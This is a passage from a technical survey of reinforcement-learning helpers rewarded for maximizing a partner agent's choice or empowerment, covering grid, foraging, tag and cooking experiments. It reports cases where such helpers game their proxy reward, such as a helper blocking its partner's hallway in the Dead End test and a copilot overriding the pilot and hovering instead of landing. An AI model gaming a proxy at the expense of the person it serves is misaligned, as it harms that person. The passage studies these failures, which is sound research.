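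Conditioning on the helper's actions never raises the entropy of the future state, because learning something about a variable never raises its average uncertainty. The reduction is the mutual information between the helper's actions and the future state, which measures how much the helper's behavior determines what happens. The earlier bound also holds on average. *Alternative Entropy Bounds for Perfect Matchings in Bipartite Graphs* proves that a conditional entropy is at most the average logarithm of the number of values still possible. If the helper opens a door half the time, leaving the partner eight cells when it does and four when it doesn't, the conditional entropy of the partner's choice is at most 2.5 bits, the average of 3 and 2.

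This correction removes only the helper's movements. If a bystander walks around in the same space, its position is also part of the state, and its unpredictability raises the partner's measured choice. Chance in the environment raises it too. A partner that tries to stand still on ice, but slides to one of four cells with equal odds, has an entropic choice of 2 bits and no control. *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems* (2023) separates the variety an agent produces through deliberate control from the variety produced by randomness, and defines empowerment by the first, while entropic choice includes both. A designer can reduce the problem by removing other moving things from the state description or conditioning on them too, but a helper trained near ice would still have a reason to lead its partner onto it.

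Immediate choice needs no correction of this kind, because the helper's movements aren't part of the partner's action. The helper's movements can affect that action only by changing the situation in which the partner chooses.

### Two checks

Franzmeyer and colleagues first checked the measures on a small grid with the partner alone, moving at random. All three were higher in open cells than in dead ends. A hand calculation for a partner that picks evenly among five actions, four moves and staying put, shows how this comes about:

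| Measure | Open cell | Closed end of a corridor |
|---|---|---|
| Discrete choice, two steps ahead | 13 states | 3 states |
| Entropic choice, two steps ahead | 3.54 bits | 1.08 bits |
| Immediate choice, counting all five actions | 2.32 bits | 2.32 bits |
| Immediate choice, leaving out blocked moves | 2.32 bits | 1 bit |

Immediate choice ranks the open cell higher only if blocked moves don't count as actions or the partner has learned to avoid them. If either condition holds, the check shows that all three measures depend on the shape of the space. It can't show how habits affect the measures, because a partner that moves at random has no habits. It also can't show whether a partner in a high-scoring cell is closer to its goal.

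The second check addresses that question by comparing the immediate choice of a poorly supported partner with that of a well supported one in the two larger games. In foraging, where the partner needs another agent's help with some apples, immediate choice was 19.1% of its maximum with poor support and 55.3% with good support. In tag, where chasers pursue the partner, it was 26.9% and 56.7%. Immediate choice is at its maximum when the partner is equally likely to take any of its actions. For a partner with five actions, the tag figures are equivalent to choosing evenly among about 1.5 actions with poor support and 2.5 with good support.

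The differences are large and both are in the expected direction, so immediate choice may be a usable proxy in these games, but the evidence is limited. Each game has only two conditions, and two points always lie on a line, so any difference would look like a correlation. If the direction were random, both games would still show the expected one a quarter of the time. Good support also changes many things at once, such as where the partner stands and how many apples are left, so the comparison can't show that raising the partner's immediate choice would raise its reward.

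The link between choice and success also can't hold up to the maximum. A partner at 100% of its maximum is equally likely to take any action, so it has no preference among them. A partner with no goal in reach behaves this way, and it needs a helper that gives it a reason to prefer something. The link must therefore weaken or reverse somewhere above 55%, but two conditions aren't enough to determine where.

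A stronger test would compare the partner's choice with its reward across many helpers of varying skill and several training runs. It should include helpers that raise the partner's choice without helping, such as one that keeps its partner in the open and away from the apple.

### Which measure to use

The choice of measure usually depends on the size of the environment. On a small grid, forecasting is computationally feasible, and the designer can compute both discrete and entropic choice. If the two measures rank situations differently, the partner's probabilities are very uneven, and it is worth finding out why before training. In a large game, forecasting may take too much computation, and immediate choice may be the only practical option.

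All three measures describe how varied the partner's future is, but not whether the partner causes the variety. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* makes a similar criticism of measures based on which states are reachable. An assistant can weaken the influence of a person's actions while someone else's actions keep the same states reachable, and these measures would not change.

| Measure | What the helper needs | What it ignores | Where it fits |
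|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete choice | A list of separate states and a record of which ones the partner can enter within the horizon | How likely each state is, so a one-in-a-thousand accident counts as much as a daily route | Small environments with few accidents, where rare options matter |
| Entropic choice | The probability of each future state, after conditioning on the helper's actions | Why the probabilities are uneven, and whether the partner or chance produces the variety | Environments where the helper can forecast the partner's movements and the partner varies its behavior |
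| Immediate choice | The partner's probability of taking each action now | Everything beyond the next action, and whether different actions have different results | Large games where the partner's policy is available and few actions are blocked or redundant |

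## Rewarding the partner's control instead of its range of states

Unlike entropic choice, empowerment measures only the variety of states that the partner's own actions produce. Four projects have used it in agents that assist or cooperate, and each estimates it differently.

### Maximized and effective empowerment

Suppose an observer knows the odds of where the partner will be in *n* steps. Learning which actions the partner will take usually removes some of the uncertainty. The average reduction, in bits, is the mutual information between the actions and the later state:

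$$I(A_P^{n};S_{t+n}\mid s_t) = H(S_{t+n}\mid s_t) - H(S_{t+n}\mid A_P^{n}, s_t)$$

Here $A_P^{n}$ is the partner's next *n* actions. The formula starts from entropic choice and subtracts the uncertainty that remains when these actions are known.

The result depends on how often the partner takes each action. Maximized empowerment, the version that Du and colleagues define, uses whichever odds give the highest value:

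$$\mathrm{Emp}^n(s_t)=\max_{\omega}\; I_{\omega}(A_P^{n};S_{t+n}\mid s_t)$$

The distribution ω gives a probability to every sequence of *n* actions. It is used only in the calculation, and the partner never has to choose actions according to it. Effective empowerment, a term from *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, uses the partner's actual policy instead.

Effective and maximized empowerment can differ, for example at the closed end of a corridor, where only one of the partner's five actions moves it. If the partner picks evenly among the five, its effective empowerment one step ahead is 0.72 bits. The maximum is 1 bit, which it would reach by stepping out half the time. If the partner always steps out, its maximized empowerment is still 1 bit, but its effective empowerment is 0, because an observer learns nothing from an action that was already certain.

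Franzmeyer and colleagues give two conditions under which empowerment equals entropic choice. The calculation must use the partner's own policy, and each action must have only one possible outcome, so that the term subtracted for chance is zero. With a helper present, the calculation must also condition on the helper's actions, or the helper's movements will count as chance.

### A slippery floor

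The partner on ice slides to one of four cells at random whichever direction it tries, so its entropic choice is 2 bits. Learning its action doesn't reduce an observer's uncertainty about where it will land, so its empowerment is 0 in both forms. On a dry floor, where each direction leads reliably to its own cell, entropic choice and empowerment are both 2 bits for a partner that picks each direction equally often.

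Now suppose the helper can scatter sand on the ice, so that the partner goes where it intends 70% of the time and to each of the other three cells 10% of the time. Entropic choice is still 2 bits, so a helper that maximizes it gains nothing by using the sand. Empowerment rises from 0 to 0.64 bits.

A wandering bystander's movements also add nothing to the partner's empowerment, because knowing the partner's actions doesn't make those movements easier to predict. On a deterministic grid with no bystander, control and variety are the same, and the result depends on whether the calculation uses the partner's real habits or the best possible ones.

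### Companions in a dungeon game

The 2016 game companion of Guckelsberger and colleagues plans each move and does not learn. Its method, coupled empowerment maximization, runs in a turn-based dungeon game where characters can move, shoot or wait. For each action it could take, the companion works out how the enemies would respond and what the player might do next, then computes the three terms of its weighted sum in the resulting states. One term, which the researchers call transfer empowerment, is the companion's influence on what the player senses.

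Each term visibly changes the companion's behavior. If it maximized only its own empowerment, the companion would stay in the middle of a room and avoid corridors, where many of its moves achieve nothing. Transfer empowerment, with a weight of at least 0.3, makes it follow the player through a corridor. The companion prefers to stand diagonally from the player because the player's empowerment falls when the companion is in the way.

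The plain formula also caused two problems. The companion looked only two actions ahead, so it ignored any threat that would take longer than that to kill the player. Guckelsberger and colleagues made characters' actions fail more often as their health fell, so that every injury lowered empowerment. The companion also tended to run away from the player, because it assumed the player was as likely to shoot it as to make any other move. The researchers fixed this by leaving player actions that would probably kill the companion out of the calculation.

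After these changes, the companion handled a scene in which enemies threatened both characters. If the player would only be hurt, the companion saved itself first. If the player had one health point left and the player's empowerment was weighted heavily enough, the companion sacrificed itself. These are sensible choices, but the researchers adjusted the method as they went, so the scenes don't show how well it would work in an unfamiliar game. The same calculation can also work against the player, as in *New And Surprising Ways to Be Mean* (Guckelsberger, Salge and Togelius, 2018), which created enemies by minimizing coupled empowerment.

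### Assistance via Empowerment

With its added empowerment term, the reward that Du and colleagues give the helper is

$$R = R_{\text{original}} + c\cdot \mathrm{Emp}_{\text{partner}}$$

$R_{\text{original}}$ covers anything the helper should do regardless of the partner's goal, such as avoiding collisions, and *c* sets the weight of empowerment. On the grid of heavy blocks, the helper samples 1,000 simulated trajectories from a state and takes the logarithm of the number of different final arrangements of the person and blocks. It assumes the person can step into any free neighboring cell, and it doesn't know their policy or goal.

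Counting outcomes measures empowerment correctly only if each action always has the same result. On the ice, a helper that counted where simulated partners ended up would find four places and calculate 2 bits, the same as on a dry floor. This estimate therefore lacks the main advantage of empowerment over entropic choice.

Counting makes no sense for continuous positions, so Du and colleagues use the variance of the final positions. This is fast to compute but crude. A partner that ends up at either of two spots ten cells apart has a variance of 25, while one that can end up in any of five neighboring cells has a variance of 2. The second partner has more options (2.32 bits against 1) but ranks far lower by variance. Du and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes equal noise everywhere.

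On the grid, the variance approximation made the helper slower but rarely made it fail. With the person trapped in a corner, a helper that counted outcomes succeeded every time in an average of 5.24 steps, and one that used variance succeeded 99% of the time in an average of 8.79 steps. A helper that knew the goal needed 4.1 steps.

The copilot in their spacecraft-landing game used the variance version, and they tested it with simulated pilots first. One pilot took a wrong action 30% of the time. It landed successfully in 11.6% of attempts alone, 8.5% with an ordinary copilot, and 30.7% with a copilot also rewarded for empowerment. A pilot that tended to repeat its last action landed successfully slightly less often with the empowerment copilot (37.3%) than with the ordinary one (38.4%).

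Both copilots also earned reward for landing at the right site, though they couldn't see where it was, so the game doesn't show what empowerment achieves alone. The weight *c* was only 0.001. With much larger weights, the copilot overrode the pilot and hovered, which kept the spacecraft controllable but prevented it from landing. In the trial with 20 people, the evidence that participants landed more often is stronger than the evidence that they felt more in control. They rated their control over the lander at 4.7 out of 7 with the empowerment copilot and 3.6 with the ordinary one, but the difference was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of survey questions.

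### Influence between teammates

Agents that train together can come to rely on their teammates' habits and stop reacting to what they do. Van der Heiden, van Hoof and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Social Empowerment for Coordination and Communication*, use empowerment to counter this. Their agents all receive the same task reward, so the goal isn't hidden. Each agent also gets a bonus, which in one version is the influence that agent *k* could have on the next action of agent *j*:

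$$\mathrm{Emp}^{k\to j}(s_t)=\max_{\omega_k}\; I(A^k_t;A^j_{t+1}\mid s_t)$$

In one task, a speaker knows which landmark is the target and sends a symbol to a listener, which has to go to it. If the listener ignores the symbols, the transfer empowerment is 0. With three symbols, the maximum is 1.58 bits, which requires the listener to respond differently to each one. The bonus doesn't depend on whether the responses are good, so the task reward has to select for good ones.

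The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of agents, so a second version uses joint empowerment, the combined influence of all the agents' actions on the next state. Both versions learn a model of the environment and train neural networks to estimate a lower bound on the mutual information. Van der Heiden and colleagues compared them with standard multi-agent training methods on the speaker task, a task in which agents spread out to cover landmarks, and a driving simulator. They report that their method reached higher rewards sooner and had a higher success rate.

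In follow-up work, van der Heiden, van Hoof and colleagues (2022) made the speaker task harder in *Reliably Re-Acting to Partner's Actions with the Social Intrinsic Motivation of Transfer Empowerment*. They used six unmarked landmarks and five symbols, so the speaker could no longer name the target and probably had to steer the listener step by step. They report that the bonus improved performance across three levels of difficulty.

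These results concern teamwork on a known task and don't show that empowerment can stand in for a partner's unknown goal. But the work gives a reason to prefer the maximized form. Mutual information under the agents' actual policies can't exceed the entropy of either agent's actions, so a bonus for it rewards agents for varying their behavior even after they have found the best action. Maximized empowerment measures how an agent would react if its teammate acted differently, so both agents can settle on one good action without losing the bonus.

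### Learning empowerment from experience

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* uses effective empowerment, partly because a helper can estimate it from what the partner does. This measure also ignores abilities that the partner never uses. Its disadvantage, which van der Heiden and colleagues identified, is that it falls as the partner becomes more decisive, even if the partner's situation is no worse.

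The method, Empowerment via Successor Representations (ESR), looks at how the partner's current action affects a state some random number of steps later, with nearer steps more likely. It trains three neural networks, each of which turns its input into a list of numbers:

- One network takes the current state and both agents' actions.
- Another takes the current state and the helper's action only.
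- The last takes a later state.

Training is a matching exercise. From a batch of recorded moments and later states, the networks learn to give high scores to pairs that belong together and low scores to the rest. After ideal training, a pair's score is the logarithm of how much likelier the later state is, given the recorded moment, than it is overall, plus a constant. Subtracting the score that leaves out the partner's action from the score that includes it gives the helper's reward, which apart from a constant is

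$$r = \log\frac{P(\text{later state}\mid \text{state, both actions})}{P(\text{later state}\mid \text{state, helper's action})}$$

Suppose the partner is at a fork and turns left or right equally often, into separate rooms. Once it turns left, its probability of ending up in the left room doubles from 1/2 to 1, so the helper's reward is 1 bit. On the ice, the partner's action changes no probabilities, so the reward is 0. Unlike the counting method, this reward distinguishes control from chance, as empowerment does.

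The paper's theorem gives a lower bound on the partner's average reward, but only when the discount factor is close enough to 1. When the helper looks very far ahead and every state stays reachable, a single action barely affects where a partner with a given goal ends up. The action is still informative because it is a clue to the partner's goal, which determines where the partner spends its time. The proof shows that a Boltzmann-rational partner's actions can reveal much about its goal only if the partner is also earning reward. The guarantee therefore applies when empowerment mostly measures how clearly actions reveal goals, which isn't the everyday meaning of control. The theorem doesn't specify a threshold for the discount factor, so it may not cover the experiments, where the standard setting was 0.9.

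The experiments used simulated partners. On the block grid of Du and colleagues, with the original two blocks, ESR reached about the same reward as Assistance via Empowerment but learned more slowly. With five, seven and ten blocks it did much better, and Assistance via Empowerment did worse than a helper that moved at random. The other test was Overcooked, a cooking game in which the partner, a policy trained to imitate human play, prepares dishes while the helper moves ingredients around the kitchen. The scores are the team's average reward:

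| Kitchen | ESR | Helper that infers the partner's reward | Assistance via Empowerment | Random helper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

ESR scored highest in all three kitchens, 21% to 40% above the random helper. The other two trained helpers were weak baselines, since both did far worse than the random helper in Cramped Room. The comparison doesn't include a reward-sharing helper, so it can't show how much of the possible improvement ESR achieved. It also lacks a helper that maximizes range of choice.

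One recorded episode shows the appeal of the approach and a possible drawback. In Coordination Ring, the ESR helper waited for its partner to put an onion in an empty pot and then added another to it, although a second pot was nearly full. The helper followed its partner's lead, but filling the second pot might have produced a meal sooner.

The paper also points out that someone has to decide whose empowerment to maximize. This choice matters when a bystander is present, a case that the Disempower-Grid environments were built in 2025 to study.

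### A direct comparison

Franzmeyer and colleagues ran Assistance via Empowerment on their door grid and on the layout with the corridor, where the door is always open and the helper only has to keep out of the way. They tried every look-ahead horizon from 1 to 12:

| Horizon | Opens the door | Keeps the corridor clear |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | Yes |
| 2 | Yes | Yes |
| 3 to 5 | Yes | No |
| 6 to 12 | No | No |

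Only a horizon of 2 passed both tests, and the published code's default of 10 failed both. Their own helper is easier to set up because, with the higher discount factor, a designer can choose any long horizon, while the rival needs a particular short one that the designer would have to find by trial.

They suspect that the rival method's estimate mixes the helper's empowerment with the partner's. This is plausible, since the estimate on the original block grid counts the positions of the blocks, which only the helper can move. But they didn't test this hypothesis, for example by removing the helper's part from the estimate and repeating the sweep.

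The comparison also favored their method because they tried two discount factors for their own helper but ran the rival method with the settings its authors suggested, varying only the horizon. Other settings might have widened the range of horizons at which the rival worked.

The result also doesn't show that range of choice is a better objective than control. Each move on these grids has only one possible outcome, so empowerment under the partner's own policy equals entropic choice. A helper that computed this empowerment exactly, while conditioning on its own actions, would get the same rewards as the entropic-choice helper and pass the same tests. The rival method's failures must therefore come from its assumptions about how the partner moves, its estimation method or its settings.

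### What each method needs

| Method | What it needs to know about the partner | Model of the environment | Main computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coupled empowerment maximization | Possible actions and what the partner can sense | The complete rules of the game | A search through future moves on every turn |
| Assistance via Empowerment | Position and possible moves | A simulator | Many short simulations during training |
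| Social empowerment | The shared reward, and all agents' actions and observations during training | Learned during training | Extra neural networks |
| ESR | The action taken at each step | None | About 5 to 10 hours per training run |
| Entropic choice | None beyond the sequence of states | Transition probabilities estimated by counting | About 15 minutes on the door grid |

The times come from different tasks and hardware, so they indicate only the scale of the computation.

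Franzmeyer and colleagues object that empowerment requires a simulator. This objection applies to the maximized form, because its calculation covers action sequences that the partner may never try, and observation alone may never reveal their results. The number of sequences also grows quickly with length. An agent with six actions has 36 two-step sequences and about 60 million ten-step sequences.

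ESR doesn't need a simulator because it measures only what the partner does, but it still has to see the partner's actions, which states don't always reveal. A partner pushing against a locked door and one standing still next to it produce the same sequence of positions. In a video game the helper can read the controller, but a helper watching a person would have to infer the action, and *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* leaves this to future work. ESR also has to learn by acting alongside its partner, so the partner has to put up with its mistakes during training.

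## Comparing the helper with one that shares the partner's reward

On the door grid, a reward-sharing helper always opens the door, so a choice-maximizing helper can at best match it. Franzmeyer and colleagues also compared the two kinds of helper in foraging, handing out resources and a game of tag. They did about equally well in the first two, but the choice-maximizing helpers did much better in tag. This is surprising because the reward-sharing helpers were trained on the same reward that the researchers used to judge success.

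### Foraging

In the foraging game, two agents move around a grid with apples. They collect an apple only if they stand on different sides of it at the same time, so a partner on its own collects nothing.

Franzmeyer and colleagues first trained two agents together and rewarded both equally for every apple. They then froze one of them to serve as the partner and replaced its teammate with an untrained helper. The partner had learned to forage with a cooperative teammate and kept playing as if it had one. The helper had to learn to go to the apple its partner was heading for and stand on the other side of it.

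They compared four helpers by how much reward the partner collected from apples:

- The choice-maximizing helper received the partner's immediate choice, computed from the partner's own policy, as its reward.
- The reward-sharing helper received the partner's own reward for each apple.
- A third helper moved at random.
- A fourth maximized state entropy, a method from single-agent exploration that rewards an agent for visiting a wide variety of states.

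Over five training runs with different random seeds, the choice-maximizing helper ended close to the reward-sharing one and far above the other two. The reward-sharing helper is a demanding standard because it learns under the same conditions as the partner's original teammate, which had learned to forage well. The result for state entropy was weak. A helper can produce plenty of variety by wandering around the grid without ever standing next to an apple, so variety helps the partner only if it is in the partner's own choices.

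Five runs can show only that the two helpers perform similarly. If both helpers' results vary equally between runs, a standard significance test detects a gap between their averages only when it is at least about 1.5 times the standard deviation between runs. The test could therefore miss a moderate advantage for the reward-sharing helper.

### Handing out resources

The resource task is scored by how often the two consumers' attempts to use a resource fail. This failure rate was 0.336 with a random helper, 0.081 with a reward-sharing helper, and between 0.071 and 0.082 with the choice-maximizing helpers.

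On their own, these figures suggest that choice is as good a training signal as the consumers' reward, or slightly better. But no helper can bring the failure rate to zero, because a consumer can use only what it already holds or what the helper gives it, and demand sometimes exceeds supply. The lowest possible long-run failure rate in this task is 1/12, or about 0.083.

Every trained helper scored slightly below this floor, which is possible because episodes last only ten steps. What the consumers hold at the start can cover some of their early attempts, and this lowers the failure rate much more over ten steps than over a thousand. If an episode contained ten attempts, one fewer failure in every ten episodes would be enough to lower the rate from 0.081 to 0.071.

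The task therefore can't show whether either objective is better. A choice-maximizing helper does learn to hand out resources about as well as possible, unlike a random helper. Comparing the two objectives would require a harder version of the task in which a good helper still has room to improve, for instance with more consumers or with tastes that change during the episode.

### Tag

In tag, three pursuers chase the partner around an open arena. The pursuers earn reward for catching it, and the partner loses reward whenever they do or when it leaves the arena. Franzmeyer and colleagues changed the game in three ways:

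- They added three helpers, whose task was to protect the partner.
- They trained the partner and the pursuers beforehand, with no helpers in the arena.
- They gave the helpers a small penalty for crossing the boundary, to speed up training.

The choice-maximizing helpers received this boundary penalty as well as the reward for the partner's immediate choice, so their reward was not purely a measure of choice. To allow for this, the researchers also trained helpers on the penalty alone, and reward-sharing helpers with and without it. The score is the number of times the pursuers catch the partner in an episode, so lower is better:

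| Helpers | Catches per episode | Change from no helpers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.55 | |
| Random | 7.12 | −6% |
| Boundary penalty only | 6.80 | −10% |
| Partner's reward | 6.94 | −8% |
| Partner's reward and boundary penalty | 6.80 | −10% |
| Partner's choice and boundary penalty | 2.87 | −62% |

Random helpers reduce catches a little, probably because they sometimes get in a pursuer's way. Helpers that learn only to stay inside the arena do slightly better, although they aren't rewarded for protecting anyone. Adding the partner's reward to the boundary penalty leaves the number of catches at 6.80. So the reward-sharing helpers seem to have learned almost nothing about protection, and the choice-maximizing helpers beat a baseline that had failed to learn its task.

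The failure can't lie in the objective. Write $J_P(\pi)$ for the partner's expected total reward when the three helpers follow the joint policy $\pi$. The reward-sharing helpers are trained to find the policy with the highest value:

$$\pi_{\text{share}}^{*} = \arg\max_{\pi} J_P(\pi), \qquad\text{so}\qquad J_P(\pi_{\text{share}}^{*}) \;\ge\; J_P(\pi_{\text{choice}})$$

The reward-sharing helpers could have learned the same policy as the choice-maximizing helpers, and it would have earned them more reward. The partner's reward doesn't exactly match the number of catches because it includes a penalty for leaving the arena, but that is unlikely to explain a gap this large. The reward-sharing helpers stayed at 6.80 because their training did not find a good policy.

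### Dense and sparse rewards

Franzmeyer and colleagues suggest that the difference lies in how often each reward gives the learner information. The reward-sharing helpers had a sparse reward, which was zero at most steps and changed only when a pursuer caught the partner or someone crossed the boundary. The choice-maximizing helpers had a dense reward, which varied from step to step, so they could tell quickly whether their last move was an improvement.

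This explanation is plausible, though the researchers did not test it. At seven catches per episode, the penalty for being caught is not especially rare. Its timing may be a bigger problem. A helper prevents a catch by standing in the right place some steps earlier, and its only reward is avoiding the penalty. When a catch happens, all three helpers receive the same penalty, including any that were well placed.

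In foraging, the reward-sharing helper has neither difficulty. There is only one helper, and it gets its reward as soon as it moves next to the apple. This would explain why sharing the partner's reward worked in foraging but not in the other game.

The choice signal also had the advantage of giving the helpers some of the partner's knowledge. The partner had already learned how to escape, and the entropy of its policy, which the helpers were rewarded for, reflects whether a situation leaves it several good moves or only one. The reward-sharing helpers had to learn from the penalties which situations were dangerous.

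### A similar failure with a shared key

Malenfant and Richards, in *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, found another case in which agents that share a reward fail to learn to help. Two agents on a grid each have a locked door, but there is only one key. An agent gets 0.5 for opening its own door, and both get a further 1.0 if both doors are open within 150 steps. To earn the shared reward, the first agent to open its door has to drop the key so that the other can use it.

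Each agent sees only the nine cells around it, so when it finds the key on the floor, it can't tell whether the other agent left it there or nobody has touched it yet. Malenfant and Richards call leaving the key for the other agent a hidden gift. The giver loses nothing by dropping the key, since it has already used it and gains from the shared reward. The only difficulty is learning that dropping the key increases its reward.

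The value of dropping the key shows why this is hard:

$$\text{value of the drop} = p\,\gamma^{k} \times 1.0$$

Here *p* is the chance that the other agent finds the key and opens its door, *k* is the number of steps that takes, and γ is the discount factor. Suppose that γ is 0.99, that the other agent would need 50 steps, and that early in training it succeeds only 5% of the time. Dropping the key is then worth about 0.03, compared with 0.5 for opening one's own door. An agent that drops the key before using it also risks its own 0.5. And *p* changes as the other agent learns, so each agent is trying to estimate a quantity that keeps changing.

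Malenfant and Richards trained agents with nine learning algorithms, including several designed to work out which agent's actions earned a shared reward. With all nine, the agents opened both doors less often than agents that acted at random. With some algorithms, they stopped dropping the key altogether. Showing the agents whether their door was open and whether they held the key did not help.

When each agent was shown its own last action, simple policy-gradient agents, which adjust the probabilities of their actions directly according to the reward that follows, obtained the shared reward much more often than random agents did. They could now connect the reward with having dropped the key. The more elaborate algorithms still failed. Results for the successful agents varied a lot, and Malenfant and Richards reduced the variation with a correction to the learning rule that accounts for the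 other agent's learning. A version that uses only the agent's own policy was the most stable.

The key task differs from tag because each agent has its own goal and sees little of the grid. But it shows that even when a shared reward is the right objective, agents can learn nothing about helping from it if the benefit comes late and depends on another agent. It also shows that a sophisticated algorithm doesn't necessarily solve this problem, so the poor results in tag needn't mean that Franzmeyer and colleagues set up their baseline carelessly.

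A measure of choice might give the missing signal in the key task, because dropping the key immediately adds to what the other agent can do. Malenfant and Richards didn't train a helper on such a measure. Unlike the helpers in tag, it would often be unable to see its partner, because its view covers only nine cells.

### What a fair test would add

The comparison in tag would be more informative if the reward-sharing helpers also had a dense signal. One way to provide it without changing their objective is potential-based shaping. Let $V(s)$ be a forecast of the partner's future reward from state *s*, learned from the partner's earlier play. At every step, the helpers receive the partner's reward $R_P$ plus the discounted change in the forecast:

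$$R'_t = R_P(s_t) + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

Suppose the forecast is −2 when a pursuer has a clear path to the partner and −1 once a helper blocks it. With a discount factor of 0.95, the helper receives 0.95 × (−1) + 2 = 1.05 as soon as it moves into the path, without having to wait and notice that no catch happened.

The addition can't make a bad policy look good in the long run, because the extra terms cancel. Over an episode of *T* steps,

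$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^{t}\left[\gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)\right] = \gamma^{T}V(s_T) - V(s_0)$$

If the designer sets the forecast to zero at the end of the episode, only $-V(s_0)$ remains. The helpers can't influence the starting state, so this term shifts every policy's total reward by the same amount and doesn't change which policy is best.

If reward-sharing helpers with this signal allowed 2.87 catches per episode or fewer, density would be enough to explain the original result. If they still allowed nearly seven, the advantage of choice would have to come from something else. The first outcome seems more likely because the reward-sharing helper did well in foraging, but nobody appears to have run this test.

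Another control would test whether a dense reward alone is enough. It could reward the helpers at each step for the distance between the partner and its nearest pursuer. This reward is as dense as immediate choice, but the designer has to know that the partner wants to avoid the pursuers. The choice reward was meant to work without that knowledge, so it would keep that advantage even if the distance reward worked equally well.

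Continuing to train the choice-maximizing helpers on the partner's reward could help show how close 2.87 is to the best possible result. These helpers would already be able to protect the partner, so the sparse penalty would only have to refine their behavior. If catches then dropped much further, that would mean choice is a good starting point but an imperfect goal.

The pursuers learned to hunt in an arena without protectors, so some of the helpers' success may come from facing opponents that had never had to get around anyone. Training the pursuers again with the helpers present would show how much of the protection remains. The partner also never learned to use its protectors and might do better if it were trained with them.

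### Agents that weigh others' rewards against their own

The helpers in these experiments have no goals of their own, except staying inside the arena in the game of tag. Other researchers start with agents that already have their own rewards and try to make them consider others. This is a different problem, because helping can reduce such an agent's own reward.

One solution is to let agents give each other part of their reward. This gives them a reason to help, and it makes reward denser because a helpful agent receives it as soon as its teammate chooses to give it. However, others may take the reward and give nothing back. Kong, Huang and colleagues address this with an algorithm called LASE, in which an agent adjusts how much of its reward it gives each of the others according to how it rates their relationship. An agent can only reward help that it notices, though, and in the key task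 the agent being helped can't notice it.

In *Evolving intrinsic motivations for altruistic behavior*, Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2019) used a process modeled on natural selection to find motives for agents in intertemporal social dilemmas, where an action that benefits an individual now harms the group later. Each agent learns during its lifetime from internal rewards, which selection shapes across generations. Selection acts at more than one level, so a motive can spread because it benefits a group even if it harms the individual. This method needs many generations of agents, and the motives it produces suit the dilemma in which they evolved. A designer who trains a helper to maximize its partner's choices specifies the motive in one formula and doesn't have to search for it.

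Senadeera, Karimpanal and colleagues (2022), in *Sympathy-based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, give an agent a mixture of its own reward and an estimate of the other agent's reward, inferred from the other's behavior:

$$R_{\text{sympathetic}} = \beta\, R_{\text{own}} + (1-\beta)\, R_{\text{other}}$$

The weight β is the degree of selfishness. At 1 the agent considers only itself, and at 0 only the other. Senadeera and colleagues let β depend on the situation. After each action, they compare the total reward that each agent can expect from the resulting state:

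$$\beta = \frac{1}{1+e^{-c\rho}}, \qquad \rho = \frac{V_{\text{other}} - V_{\text{own}}}{\max\left|V_{\text{other}} - V_{\text{own}}\right|}$$

The maximum covers the states that the agent's alternative actions could have led to. If the action leaves the other agent much better off than the agent itself, ρ is positive and the agent becomes more selfish. If it leaves the other much worse off, the agent becomes more sympathetic. The designer sets the constant *c*, which determines how sharply β changes.

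Senadeera and colleagues tested this in the video game Pac-Man, where the player can eat a special pellet and then earn 50 points for harming the ghost that is chasing it. The sympathetic agent harmed the ghost less often than the selfish one and won more often. They suspect that it won more because its policy was simpler to learn, since it avoided the ghost all the time and not only when the ghost was dangerous. As in tag, training on a reward other than the goal itself helped an agent do better on that goal, probably because it made learning easier.

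With *c* = 1, the average selfishness was 0.27 for actions that harmed the ghost and 0.86 for actions that led to the player's death. The second figure is above 0.73, the highest β the formula allows if ρ stays between −1 and 1, as intended. The agent predicts the outcomes of its alternative actions with a learned model, and errors in that model would explain the excess.

Senadeera and colleagues also used grids with a door, which allow a closer comparison with the choice-maximizing helper. The learning agent collects its own pellets for 10 points each. Only the learning agent can open the door, and it loses 1 point for doing so. The other agent needs the door open to reach some or all of its pellets. A selfish agent gains nothing from opening it. The sympathetic agent usually opened the door and still finished its own task. At higher values of *c*, it opened the door more often but completed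 its own task less often.

The rewards that the sympathetic agent inferred for the other agent were often wrong in detail. On the grid where the other agent was locked away from all its pellets, the inferred reward was 10.8 for the open door and only 1.2 for eating a pellet, as if the other agent wanted the door open for its own sake. The behavior was still helpful because the other agent needed the door open. A choice-maximizing helper also values the open door, but it does so by design, without inferring rewards or knowing anything about the pellets. On the second grid, where only one of the other agent's pellets was behind the door, the inferred reward for the open door was −2.3. The sympathetic agent opened the door there because it had correctly inferred that the other agent wanted its pellets.

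## Finding and fixing cases where the helper hinders its partner

In foraging and tag, a poorly trained helper was at worst useless. But a choice-maximizing helper can also leave its partner worse off than with no helper, as some that Franzmeyer and colleagues trained did on a small grid called Dead End.

### The Dead End test

On this grid the door stays open and the partner's apple lies at the end of a hallway. The partner can reach the apple alone, so the helper only has to stay out of the way, which a reward-sharing helper always does. Franzmeyer and colleagues trained choice-maximizing helpers with look-ahead horizons of 1, 3 and 12 steps and discount factors of 0.1 and 0.7. With a short horizon and the higher discount factor, the helper blocked the entrance to the hallway. All ten runs at each setting had the same outcome, so chance in training doesn't explain the blocking.

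As a toy example, suppose the helper measures the partner's entropic choice one step ahead, assuming the partner picks at random among four moves and staying put. As before, an open cell gives 2.32 bits and a dead end gives 0.72. In a hallway cell, two actions move the partner and three leave it in place, which gives 1.37 bits.

With a discount factor of 0.7, a helper that keeps its partner in the open forever collects

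$$\frac{2.32}{1-0.7} \approx 7.74$$

If it lets the partner walk from the open cell through two hallway cells to the end and stay there, it collects

$$2.32 + 0.7 \times 1.37 + 0.7^2 \times 1.37 + \frac{0.7^3 \times 0.72}{1-0.7} \approx 4.78$$

(Both totals use unrounded entropies.) Blocking earns about 60% more, and the sum doesn't include the apple. With a discount factor of 0.1, the totals are 2.58 with blocking and 2.47 without. The helper would still gain slightly from blocking, but an error in its estimates could easily hide the difference.

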